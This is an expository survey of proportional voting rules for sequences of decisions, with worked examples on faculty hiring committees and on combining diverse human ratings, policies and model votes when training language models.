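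Secret, simultaneous ballots make it harder for voters to know which alternative is sure to win. A group can also pass nearly unanimous proposals without counting them towards anyone's satisfaction or load, so that a lone opponent gains no weight by objecting. But the threshold has to be high, because if 90% support were enough, a minority of 10% could lose every vote without ever earning a decision in return.

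Lackner and colleagues think free-riding in small groups may be rarer in practice than their theorems suggest, because members may notice and resent it.

### Decisions of unequal importance

*Election of government ministers* (Lashover, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) implemented a proposal by Rutvik Page, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon to elect a whole government at once. Voters approve candidates for each ministry, and a greedy version of PAV fills the posts so that the majority doesn't win them all. However, PAV's weights depend only on how many of the elected ministers a voter approved, so a minority could get its share of the posts without getting any of the powerful ones.

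A group can check for this by adding up the budgets, or the years of commitment, of the decisions each camp has won. If one camp wins its share of the decisions but hardly any of the money, counting every decision equally has produced an unfair result for that camp.

One remedy is to give each decision a weight and set its load under Phragmén's rule equal to that weight. Suppose camps of 60 and 40 voters make one decision with a weight of 4, followed by four with a weight of 1 each. Under the ordinary rule, the 60 win the large decision and two small ones, which leaves the 40 with 25% of the total weight. With weighted loads, the 60 win the large decision and one small one, and the 40 win the other three, or 37.5% of the weight. The PJR proof assumes equal loads, so it doesn't automatically carry over to this version.

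The group should agree on the weights before anyone knows how members will vote. If each member could set her own weights, she would have another way to misreport. A simpler solution is to keep separate series for major and minor decisions, so that a camp can't receive its whole share in minor ones. This works badly if there are only a few major decisions, because a small camp's share of them then rounds down to zero.

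### Decisions that depend on each other

Sharing decisions can produce combinations that nobody wants. Suppose a village votes on whether to build a swimming pool and whether to hire a lifeguard. Half the voters say yes to both and half say no to both. If each camp wins one decision, the village gets a pool without a lifeguard or a lifeguard without a pool. Round-by-round majority avoids this if one camp is even slightly larger.

 

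Conditional ballots let voters express such links. In *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024), a voter lists the other issues her opinion depends on and states what she approves for each combination of outcomes. All the villagers could approve hiring a lifeguard if there is a pool and not hiring one if there isn't, so only the pool would remain in dispute. The ballots can get long, because an opinion that depends on three yes/no questions has eight cases. The rule in *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control in Conditional Approval Voting* (2022) generalises round-by-round majority, so it doesn't guarantee minorities a share.

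Links can also undermine PAV. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023) proves that PAV satisfies EJR only if the permitted combinations form a matroid, meaning that any smaller permitted set of choices can add some choice from any larger one and remain permitted. Independent rounds always form a matroid. But if a group may not choose $x$ in round one together with $y$ in round two, the set containing only $x$ can't add a choice from the permitted pair of $z$ in round one and $y$ in round two, because $z$ would be a second choice for round one and $y$ is banned with $x$. The usual proof that PAV satisfies EJR also fails, because it replaces one decision at a time and a link may forbid the replacement.

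Signs of trouble include decisions the group has to reverse and later ballots that contradict earlier ones. The easiest remedy is to vote on closely linked questions as a single package, weighted by the package's importance. Otherwise, the group can decide the main question first and let voters adjust their later ballots, as Chandak and colleagues suggest for online rules.

### Control over the order

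Lackner and colleagues note that a series of decisions may be ordered by time or by importance. Whoever sets the order can influence which decisions each group wins. With camps of 60 and 40 voters, Phragmén's rule gives the first decision to the 60, the second to the 40 and the third to the 60. A chair from the larger camp can therefore put a trivial matter second and important ones first and third. Both camps still win their usual number of decisions, so counting wins won't reveal the problem.

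The group can test for it by rerunning the old ballots with the decisions in many random orders. If the chair's camp did better on important decisions than in nearly all of these runs, the original order is worth examining. To prevent the problem, the group can draw the order by lot or fix it before anyone knows the alternatives. If all the ballots are available in advance, the group can use PAV, whose scores don't depend on the order, though it still needs a neutral way to break ties.

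### Questions with a right answer

Proportional rules make more sense when people want different things than when they disagree about a fact, such as whether a bridge can carry a lorry. Suppose camps of 60% and 40% of voters disagree on ten yes/no questions of fact, and the larger camp is right about eight. Deciding each question by majority vote gives eight right answers. If the larger camp instead decides six questions and the smaller camp four, assigned at random, the group gets an average of 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.6 right.

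Sharing does better than majority rule if the smaller camp is usually right. If the larger camp is right about only two questions, sharing gets 4.4 right on average, while majority rule gets two. But following the better-informed camp would get eight right, and a camp's size doesn't show how much it knows.

To find out whether this is a problem, a group can record its members' factual predictions and later compare them with what happened. If decisions that went to one camp because of its earlier losses turn out wrong unusually often, compensating for losses is leading the group to make mistakes. The group should settle factual questions separately, using evidence and members' track records, and then vote on what to do. The factual answers shouldn't count towards anyone's satisfaction or load, because otherwise a member could gain weight by denying something she knows to be true.

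## Hiring a series of people by committee vote

Chandak and colleagues give faculty hiring as one use for proportional rules. They say that if 20% of a department works on one topic and votes for candidates in it, the department should hire at least one such candidate every five years. Sequential Phragmén suits this situation because a department doesn't know who will apply in future or how many posts it will get. Its guarantee applies to the whole period since the first hire, so such a group can expect two hires in ten years, but not necessarily one in each five-year period.

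### Running the vote

Before it sees any applications, the department lists who can vote. Members on leave should send in a ballot, so that they don't return with extra influence. Shah and colleagues instead tested a model that learns each member's preferences from earlier ballots and votes for her when she is absent. In their simulations, this typically made outcomes about as fair as full attendance did. But a department that hires once a year has few ballots to learn from, so a written ballot seems safer.

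The department should next decide which applicants are good enough to hire, before it votes on whom to appoint. Phragmén's rule takes no account of merit, and after enough hires a single supporter can get someone appointed. If a simple majority decides who is good enough, it can reject every applicant in a field it doesn't want. The voting rule can't correct this, because a group has no claim in a year when it has no candidate to agree on. It is safer to write down the criteria before applications arrive, consult outside assessors from the candidate's field, or require a large majority to exclude anyone.

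If no applicant passes, the department leaves the post open and all loads unchanged. "No appointment" shouldn't be an option on the ballot, because a member who approved only that option would eventually force the department to leave a post empty.

Each member then approves every remaining candidate she would be content to see hired. For each candidate, the department works out the level to which hiring them would raise their supporters' loads, and it makes an offer to the candidate with the lowest level. If that person declines, the candidate with the next lowest level gets the offer. The loads change only when somebody accepts.

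### Ten members and ten hires

Suppose six committee members want systems researchers, three want theorists, and one approves only candidates nobody else approves. Good candidates of all three kinds apply every year. The table gives levels and loads in sixths, and ties go to the larger group.

| Hire | Level for systems, theory, the lone member's candidate | Hired | Load afterwards of each of the six, each of the three, the one |
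|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 6 | Systems | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 6 | Systems (tie) | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 6 | Theory | 2, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6 | Systems | 3, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 6 | Systems (tie) | 4, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 5, 4, 6 | Theory | 4, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 5, 6, 6 | Systems | 5, 4, 0 |
| 8 | 6, 6, 6 | Systems (tie) | 6, 4, 0 |
| 9 | 7, 6, 6 | Theory (tie) | 6, 6, 0 |
| 10 | 7, 8, 6 | Lone member's candidate | 6, 6, 6 |

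After five hires the split is 4–1–0. If the tie at hire five is broken the other way, the split is 3–2–0 and the sixth hire is a systems researcher. Both splits satisfy PJR, since the exact shares of five hires are 3, 1.5 and 0.5. After ten hires the split is 6–3–1 however the ties are broken.

The next table compares this with round-by-round majority and with leximin, which divides the hires almost equally among the three camps. The last column adds the ten hires to the original ten members, assuming that each hire shares the tastes of the people who approved her and that only the original members vote.

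| Rule | Five hires | Ten hires | Department after ten hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5–0–0 | 10–0–0 | 16–3–1 |
| Leximin | 2–2–1 | 4–3–3 | 10–6–4 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 4–1–0 or 3–2–0 | 6–3–1 | 12–6–2 |

Phragmén's rule keeps the department's balance at 60%, 30% and 10%. Majority voting cuts the theorists' share from 30% to 15%, and leximin raises the share of the lone member's camp from 10% to 20%.

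The department could block the lone member's hire by requiring each candidate to have at least two approvals, which would change the ten-hire split to 7–3–0. PJR would technically still hold, because no candidate she approves of would be left on the ballot. But this rule excludes candidates for having only one supporter, so it shouldn't be presented as a quality threshold.

Members who approve more widely can help find compromises. Suppose in year five all nine members of the two larger groups approve someone who works on the theory of computer systems. Sharing the load nine ways brings each of them to a level of 0.56, below the 0.67 for either specialist, so the compromise candidate wins.

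Under Phragmén's rule, hiring a candidate whom everyone approves can change who is hired next. This violates a requirement in *Perpetual Voting* that unanimous decisions shouldn't affect others, since someone could otherwise add them to manipulate the results. If all ten members approve the same candidate in year three, the whole load falls on the theorists and the lone member, who had no load before. The next hire is then a systems researcher, but would have been a theorist without the unanimous hire. The department can avoid this by leaving all loads unchanged after a unanimous hire. PJR still holds, because such a hire gives every group a full decision, which is at least its share of one.

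Every few years, the department should compare the number of hires each group got with the number it deserved for the years in which its members agreed. It should also check how many applicants in each field failed the quality threshold. If theorists fail far more often than outside assessors would expect, the threshold may be allowing the majority to exclude them.

### Uneven supply and quality

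The supply of good candidates varies from year to year, so suppose no theorist passes the threshold in the first three years. Systems researchers get all three posts, which brings their supporters' loads to 3/6, while the loads of the theorists' supporters stay at zero. A theorist then wins year four, and year five is a tie, so the split after five hires is still 4–1–0 or 3–2–0. The theorists get at least one hire, which is more than PJR requires, because a group of three that agrees in only two years deserves 0.6 of a hire, which rounds down to zero.

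A shortage in later years does more harm. If theorists are available only in the first two years, the three members may get nobody, depending on how the tie at the second hire is broken. PJR holds however ties are broken, so a department that expects a field to run short of candidates can agree beforehand to break early ties in favour of that field's candidates.

Voters also can't show on an approval ballot how much better one candidate is than another. Suppose an outstanding systems researcher applies in year three, when it is the theorists' turn. The three theorists can approve her too, which lowers her level from 3/6 to 2/6 and ties her with their own candidate. If she wins the tie, the theorists carry the whole load and use up their turn, though they may well think she is worth it.

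### Deciding on each candidate at once

In the secretary problem, a puzzle from the 1950s, an employer wants to hire the best of a known number of candidates, who arrive one by one in random order. The employer must accept or reject each candidate before seeing the next. The standard strategy is to reject about the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them.

*Online Approval Committee Elections* (Do, Hervouin and colleagues, 2022) studies a group that fills $k$ posts using approval ballots, such as a research unit that interviews applicants one at a time. Like MES, the paper's Greedy Budgeting rule gives each voter one dollar and charges $n/k$ dollars per hire, but the group hires a candidate as soon as her supporters can pay.

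With ten members and five posts, each hire costs two dollars. The six can afford three systems researchers and the three can afford one theorist. The lone member has only one dollar, so nobody can pay for the fifth post, which goes to the last candidate to arrive, whatever the members think of that candidate. With ten posts, each hire costs one dollar, and the split is 6–3–1 if enough candidates of each kind apply.

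Do and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies the committee version of PJR, which lets a group use its share of all $k$ posts if its members approve enough of the same candidates. A group large enough to deserve $\ell$ hires starts with enough money for $\ell$ hires. If it has helped pay for fewer than $\ell$, it can still afford another, so it would already have bought every candidate whom all its members approve.

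PJR allows Greedy Budgeting to waste posts on candidates whom only one member supports. In an example adapted from the paper, a committee of ten members fills ten posts. Each of the first ten candidates is approved by a different member and no one else, while the next ten are approved by everyone. The rule hires the first ten, so each member approves of one hire instead of ten.

No online rule can satisfy EJR in this setting. Do and colleagues prove that when there are many posts, the best possible guarantee covers only groups that are larger than EJR requires by a factor of

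$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}.$$

For five posts the factor is about 2.3, so the department's six systems supporters could count on one hire instead of three, and the theorists on none. This guarantee is therefore of little use to a small department.

If the department has records of past searches, it can estimate how often members approve a candidate. Do and colleagues show how to use these estimates to calculate, as each candidate arrives, whether hiring now is better on average than keeping the post open. This method can maximise the expected PAV score, but it is practical only for small committees.

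### A divided board that scores candidates

In *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin, 2025), voters give each candidate a score. The paper's example is a mathematics department whose hiring board has equal numbers of theoretical and applied mathematicians. The board fills two posts from six candidates, who arrive in numerical order.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
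|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from theoretical mathematicians | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score from applied mathematicians | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Hiring candidates 4 and 6 gives the highest total score but leaves the theoretical side without a hire. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin propose several rules that hire one person from each field.

Greedy Budgeting treats any positive score as approval, and in the example it hires candidates 1 and 2, the first from each field. The Online Method of Equal Shares (MES) hires none of the first 37% of candidates and uses ordinary MES to pick a reference committee from them. It then runs MES again on each later candidate together with the reference committee, and hires the candidate if she displaces one of the original members. In the example, it passes over candidates 1 and 2, then hires 3 and 4.

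The Online Nash rule splits the candidates into consecutive batches, one per post, and applies the standard secretary strategy to each. It scores a candidate by how much she would raise the sum of $\log(1 + \text{score})$ over all voters, so a point counts for more when it goes to a voter who has few. It hires candidates 3 and 6 but misses candidate 4, who arrives during the observation phase, when no one is hired.

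Scores make guarantees much harder. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin prove that no online rule can guarantee groups any fixed fraction of the score that EJR would give them. In one example, ten members fill ten posts and score each candidate from 0 to 10. The first ten candidates each get one point from a different member and nothing from anybody else. A rule has to hire them all, because each member deserves one hire and may never see another candidate she likes. If the next ten candidates get ten points from everybody, there are no posts left, and each member ends up with one point instead of 100. Limiting the guarantee to much larger groups doesn't help, and neither does allowing a group to fall a few hires short.

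Greedy Budgeting can still guarantee that if a group is large enough to deserve one hire and its members all give points to the same candidate, at least one of them gives points to someone who is hired. Online MES satisfies EJR with a probability of at least $(1/e)^k$ if very many candidates arrive in random order. This lower bound is 14% for two posts and under 1% for five. It applies only when no voter gives points to more than one candidate, so it doesn't cover the mathematics department. The Online Nash rule achieves on average at least 9% of the best possible value of its objective.

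The rules did better in experiments than these guarantees suggest. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin ran them on approval ballots from 773 participatory budgeting votes, ignoring what the projects cost. Under every rule, only about 1% to 2.5% of voters were underrepresented by the EJR+ standard. The experiments also used ratings of sushi and films, and artificial elections with as few as five voters. Online BOS, a variant of Online MES that lets supporters overspend within limits, performed most consistently.

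Another experiment, the closest to a divided board, used 300 artificial elections with two camps that had no candidates in common and measured how often one camp got fewer hires than its share.

| Rule | How often the camp fell short | Average shortfall in hires |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Budgeting | 0% | 0 |
| Online Nash | 3% | 3.9 |
| Online MES | 20% | 1.9 |
| Online BOS | 27% | 0.9 |

A divided board that must decide on each candidate right away should probably use Greedy Budgeting, which protected the camp every time and is easy to carry out by hand. But it favours candidates who arrive early, so it needs a strict quality threshold. If the department can interview everyone on its shortlist before making an offer, it avoids this problem and can use Phragmén's rule.

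None of these experiments used hiring data. Chandak and colleagues describe faculty hiring only as a possible application. Neither they nor Do and colleagues nor Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin report that a real hiring committee has used one of these rules. A department may have tried one without publishing the results.

### When new colleagues get a vote

New hires usually become voters, so each decision affects later ones. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving every member and candidate a position between 0 and 1, which could represent, for example, where their work falls between theoretical and applied research. Two random candidates apply at a time, and each member votes for the one closer to their own position.

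Under majority rule, the candidate closer to the median member joins. Whatever its initial makeup, the group ends up concentrated around the middle, with 75% of its members in the middle half of the scale, compared with 50% of applicants. If the vote must be unanimous, the candidates who get in are closer and closer to the two extremes over time, because members at opposite ends prefer the same candidate only when both candidates are near the same extreme.

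Alon and colleagues didn't study rules that keep track of past decisions. Under Phragmén's rule, much depends on the load a new member starts with, a question that Lackner left open. Starting everyone at zero seems natural, but it shuts out the lone member in the example. After $w$ systems hires, the systems group has $6 + w$ members with a combined load of $w$, so its next candidate has a level of

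$$\frac{w+1}{w+6}.$$

This is always below 1, and so is the theorists' level, for the same reason. The lone member's candidate has a level of 1 and never wins.

If new members instead start with the average load of the existing members, she gets her hire in year 15, when 24 people vote. Her share of the electorate over those years, which falls from 1/10 to 1/24, adds up to 0.95 of a hire, so the timing is about right. But the proof that Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR assumes a fixed electorate, so it covers neither method.

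A simpler solution is to keep the electorate fixed for five hires, then admit the new members and reset all loads to zero. But short blocks are bad for small groups. The lone member deserves half a hire in each block, which rounds down to none every time.

### Fairness to applicants

Proportional rules protect voters but not applicants. If all ten members approve only men, every hire satisfies everybody, so PJR holds even though the department never hires a woman. Do and colleagues distinguish their model from earlier work on selecting diverse committees, which involves no voters and aims to match target proportions of demographic attributes. A department that wants demographic balance has to pursue it separately.

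Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025), in *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation*, propose that candidates with similar sets of supporters should have similar chances of being selected. They study lotteries because a rule without randomness can't achieve this when two candidates with identical support compete for one place. A department can follow the simplest part of this idea by drawing lots between candidates with the same supporters instead of letting the chair choose.

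Applicants can also lose because of earlier decisions that didn't involve them. At the third hire in the example, a systems researcher with six approvals loses to a theorist with three, because the department has already hired two systems researchers. The department can usually tell from the loads which group is likely to make the next hire, so it can say in the advertisement that it particularly welcomes applicants from that field. Others then know their chances before they apply.

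## Combining raters, models and moral theories in AI systems

Developers who train a language model on human ratings have to decide what happens when the raters disagree. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two possible responses and say which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring ones.

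The standard reward model assumes that a single set of scores $r$ describes everybody, and that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Disagreement then counts as random error. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) quotes a survey reporting that raters in studies of RLHF agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably about taste rather than error.

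### Prompts as rounds

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and others, suggests that several raters rank the responses to each prompt and that a voting rule combine the rankings. Peters criticises this proposal because it lets the same majority win on every prompt, and gives an example in which 60% of raters strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the developer combines the ratings for each prompt separately, the 60% win every time and emojis disappear from the recommended responses.

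His alternative is to treat each prompt as a round and keep track of how each rater has fared. If 40 of 100 raters like emojis and 60 don't, Sequential Phragmén would choose emojis on two prompts out of every five. If only one rater liked emojis, it would choose them on one prompt in 100, whereas maximin would choose them on half.

Peters did not test this idea, and a test would need data that records who rated what. Anonymous comparisons aren't enough even for the simpler aim of working out the average reward across different types of rater, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. An approximate correction is possible if each comparison comes with a second one by the same person. Each rater also sees only a few prompts, and ratings mix taste with judgements about which answer is correct. A proportional rule shouldn't divide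 outcomes between competing judgements of correctness.

Proportionality could also get lost later in training, as Peters warns. The developer normally penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, the best trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

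Suppose the voting rule recommends emojis on 40% of prompts, with no pattern to which ones. The reward model then learns to score responses without emojis $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. If the original model used emojis half the time, the trained model uses them 40% of the time when $\beta = 1$, but less than 2% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$.

Tracking raters would have achieved nothing in this case because 40% of the individual ratings already favoured emojis. It helps only if the reward model can learn where emojis belong, for example in casual chat but not in legal advice.

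### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) take the maximin approach to the same problem in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a single reward model must misrepresent some groups, and their lower bound on the error rises as a group gets smaller or its tastes get more unusual.

Their method divides raters into groups without knowing in advance who belongs together. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits each reward model to its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. It then trains one language model $\pi$ to achieve

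$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; F_u(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average score from group $u$'s reward model and the last term is the penalty for moving away from the original model. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to please that group.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Ordinary RLHF can therefore overlook a minority that would be easy to please, but the experiment didn't test what happens when pleasing one group displeases the other.

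The larger experiment trained Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and used GPT-4 in place of human raters. The grouping step put every simulated rater in the right group after four iterations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, for one of three pairs of groups. The ratios give the relative sizes of the two groups in the data for ordinary RLHF.

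| Training method | Wins by the first group's standards | Wins by the second group's standards |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF, groups 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF, groups 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Ordinary RLHF clearly fails the second group when it is small. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on groups of equal size here, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. Averaged over both groups, MaxMin-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF by 4.8 percentage points for this pair and by 1.4 and 2.4 points for the other two. With 50 test prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance.

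### Why a tiny group weighs as much as a large one

*MPO* (2025) shows that the MaxMin-RLHF objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that sum as low as possible. All the weight therefore goes to the worst-off group, regardless of its size.

Suppose 99 raters dislike emojis, one likes them, and the algorithm puts her in a group of her own. Each group's reward is 1 for a response it likes and 0 otherwise. If a fraction $q$ of responses contain emojis, the large group's average reward is $1-q$ and hers is $q$. Ignoring the penalty, the lower of the two is highest at $q = 1/2$, so maximin gives her as much weight as the other 99 raters combined. Maximin tends to overweight contrarians in other settings too.

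The result depends heavily on the number of groups. If the developer allows only two and the other 99 raters also disagree about something more important, the algorithm will probably group the emoji lover with some of them, and her preference will hardly count. With more groups, she may get one to herself and decide half the responses. Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on an 80/20 split and on equal groups, neither of which reveals this problem.

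Shirali and colleagues raise a different objection. Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards fits the data equally well. Doing so doesn't change how an average across groups ranks the responses, but it may change how a minimum ranks them. If the 99 raters' rewards become 2 without emojis and 1 with them, their average is $2-q$ while the lone rater's is still $q$. The smaller of the two is now largest at $q = 1$, so she gets emojis in every response, although nobody's preferences have changed.

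They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they recommend averaging over raters. But averaging brings back the majority's advantage. If all raters feel equally strongly, never using emojis gives the highest average, whether the majority against them is 99 to 1 or 60 to 40. Phragmén's rule avoids the arbitrary constants differently, by using only which responses each rater approves.

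### The case for training on the worst case

Maximizing an average can leave small groups worse off. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) give a short proof in *Which Preferences to Train On?* Suppose one policy gives 95% of cases a score of 10 and the other 5% a score of 5, while a second policy gives them 11 and 4. The second has the higher average, 10.65 against 9.75, so training on the average lowers the scores of the worst-served cases. The same happens whenever those cases make up less than half of the total and each loses as much as each of the others gains.

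The paper's method, MAESTRO, trains a single model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Each case is a different set of percentages, rather than a group of raters. During training, an adversary more often picks percentages that the model currently handles badly.

In tests with Llama 2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions, MAESTRO scored 0.76 on the mix of harmlessness and helpfulness where it did worst, compared with 0.41 for the best rival. It also had the highest average score. On a summarisation task, its score on its worst mix ranked fourth out of five.

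This is good evidence for giving difficult cases extra training, but it doesn't justify giving a lone rater half the responses. A user who asks for 80% harmlessness and one who asks for 20% get different responses, so improving one response doesn't require making the other worse. That isn't true for emoji lovers and emoji haters who share a single model. The proof is also compatible with a proportional rule, which protects a group of 5% without giving it as much weight as the other 95%.

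Lee and colleagues stop their adversary from concentrating entirely on one set of percentages, partly because training would otherwise jump from one worst case to the next. A developer could similarly restrict maximin by maximising the average reward of the worst-off five raters in 100. A lone emoji lover would then have no influence, because at least four of those five would always dislike emojis. But five emoji lovers would still get emojis in half the responses, so this method sets a threshold for minority influence without making that influence proportional.

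### Matching responses to population shares

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for proportional shares directly. It treats a language model as a lottery over possible responses to a prompt. In theory, RLHF without the penalty always chooses the response that would win most often against a randomly chosen alternative. With two responses, if support for one rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, its probability jumps from zero to one. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, has the same problem.

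The paper requires a rule to meet four conditions, or axioms. Monotonicity means that a response can't lose probability when raters rank it higher. Pareto efficiency means that the policy must favour a response that everybody prefers. The other two are new:

- Population-proportional alignment: if a fraction $w_k$ of raters rank response $k$ first, its probability must be at least $\alpha w_k$. The factor $\alpha$ is above zero and at most 1, and it can depend on the raters' rankings. At $\alpha = 1$, every group gets its exact share.
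- Population-bounded manipulability: if the raters who favour response $k$ misreport their rankings, its probability can't exceed $\gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it contains everyone.

A random ballot meets all four conditions, with exact shares. But pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each response first, since different populations can produce identical comparison results. Kim and colleagues therefore start from an upper limit. If only 33% of raters prefer $b$ to $a$, at most 33% can rank $b$ first. Let $u_i$ be the lowest support that response $i$ gets in any comparison. The algorithm sets its probability to

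$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In an example with 100 raters, 66 rank the responses $a, b, c$ from best to worst, 33 rank them $b, a, c$, and one ranks them $c, a, b$.

| Response | Ranked first by | Lowest support in a comparison | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 66% | 67% | 66.3% |
| $b$ | 33% | 33% | 32.7% |
| $c$ | 1% | 1% | 1.0% |

The lone rater gets almost exactly her share. The match is worse when many people have the same second choice. If half the raters rank the responses $a, m, b$ and the other half $b, m, a$, every comparison is a tie and each response gets a probability of one third. The groups that favour $a$ and $b$ get only two thirds of their shares, because the remaining third of the probability goes to $m$, which is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above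 $2/M$.

Their protection against manipulation also depends on second choices. If a fraction $w_k$ of raters favour response $k$, misreporting can't raise its probability above

$$\frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k}.$$

For the lone rater in the table, the limit is 1%, so she can't gain noticeably by exaggerating. But if half the other raters already preferred her favourite to each of its rivals, the limit would be about 34%. The limit that holds in all cases is $(w_k+1)/2$, or 50.5% for one rater in 100. The rule therefore limits how over-represented a group can become, but it doesn't make honesty the best strategy.

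Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, averaging the results over 50 runs of 100,000 simulated comparisons each. Raters preferred RLHF's choices to a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, NLHF's in 77% and the proportional rule's in only 60%. But $\alpha$ was zero for RLHF and NLHF and 0.49 for the proportional rule, so even its worst-served group got about half its share. Developers can choose a compromise by adjusting a setting that gives extra probability to widely supported responses. At one intermediate setting, a group that misreported its rankings gained less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 points under RLHF.

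The evidence from language models is weaker. In one of the paper's tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to name favourite colours from 1,000 simulated raters. The worst-served group got only about 9% of its share, though a standard training method gave it almost nothing. On realistic prompts, GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the responses, which makes the results harder to interpret.

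The method doesn't require records of who rated what, so it is easier to use than Peters's proposal. Without those records, however, it can't detect when the same people lose on many different prompts. Like a random ballot, it also counts only first choices, so a response that most people would accept but few rank first gets no credit for being widely acceptable.

### Combining policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies an AI system that acts over time on behalf of several people. They agree on how the environment works, but each has their own reward function. Adding up the rewards would be unfair, because doubling one person's rewards could change the result even though that person's preferences stayed the same. The paper instead uses each person's ranking of all possible policies. Since there are infinitely many policies, it measures what fraction of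 them a person considers worse than a given one.

One of the rules it adapts is the proportional veto core, which lets any $x$% of people veto about $x$% of the policies. In a simple version of the emoji example, a policy is the fraction of responses with emojis. The 99 raters who dislike emojis veto the 99% of policies with the most emojis, and the one rater who likes them vetoes the 1% with the fewest. That leaves a policy with emojis in about 1% of responses. If 60% of raters disliked emojis and 40% liked them, the remaining policy would have emojis in about 40% of responses.

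Another rule, quantile fairness, scores each policy by its position in the ranking of whoever ranks it lowest, then chooses the policy with the highest score. In the same example, the lone rater considers a fraction $q$ of policies worse than the chosen one and the others consider a fraction $1-q$ worse, so the rule chooses $q = 1/2$ regardless of how many people are on each side. Measuring satisfaction by rank removes the problem of arbitrary reward scales, but it doesn't stop a maximin rule from favouring contrarians.

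Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules and found quantile fairness especially appealing. Quantile fairness may suit cases where maximin is the better aim, but the veto core is better for a large set of raters with a few contrarians.

### Letting language models vote on the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Peters suggests combining several models by letting them vote on each token. Each model approves every token it gives a probability above some threshold, and Phragmén's rule picks the winner. Every model then receives the extended text before the next vote. Users could give some models more votes than others.

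Peters suggests that a committee could draft a compromise document using one model for each member, instructed to include that member's views. A user could also combine models that specialise in web search, writing code or making images, and use the weights to control how often each tool is used. He adds that voting might reduce false statements, since inaccurate models may make different errors while accurate ones agree. But majority voting may be better for that purpose, he notes, because the question is what is true.

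The first obstacle is deciding what the models should vote on. If they vote on tokens, a model with few votes can start a sentence that other models then finish. A model that wins 30% of the tokens may not have expressed 30% of the content, because one small word such as "not" can reverse a sentence. Models from different companies also split text into tokens differently. Voting on whole sentences avoids these problems, but two models will rarely propose the same sentence, so the votes won't show where they agree.

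Uncontroversial tokens cause another problem under Phragmén's rule. Suppose two models have 60 and 40 votes and disagree on every second token. When they disagree, the larger model wins and each of its votes takes on a load of 1/60. Both models approve the next token, and the rule shares its load so that all 100 votes end up level again. The larger model therefore wins every disputed token. PJR still holds because the smaller model approves half the tokens, but only the undisputed ones, such as "the" and "of". Leaving loads unchanged when the models agree would fix this, as with unanimous hires, and the smaller model would then win two out of every five disputed tokens. The rule would need the same correction for human raters if they agree on many prompts.

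Earlier text also influences later votes. Peters gives the example of a model told to use as many emojis as possible. After hundreds of tokens without any, it may stop proposing them because an emoji would no longer fit the style. It then votes with the majority, so it seems satisfied. He doesn't know how large this effect is or how best to deal with it.

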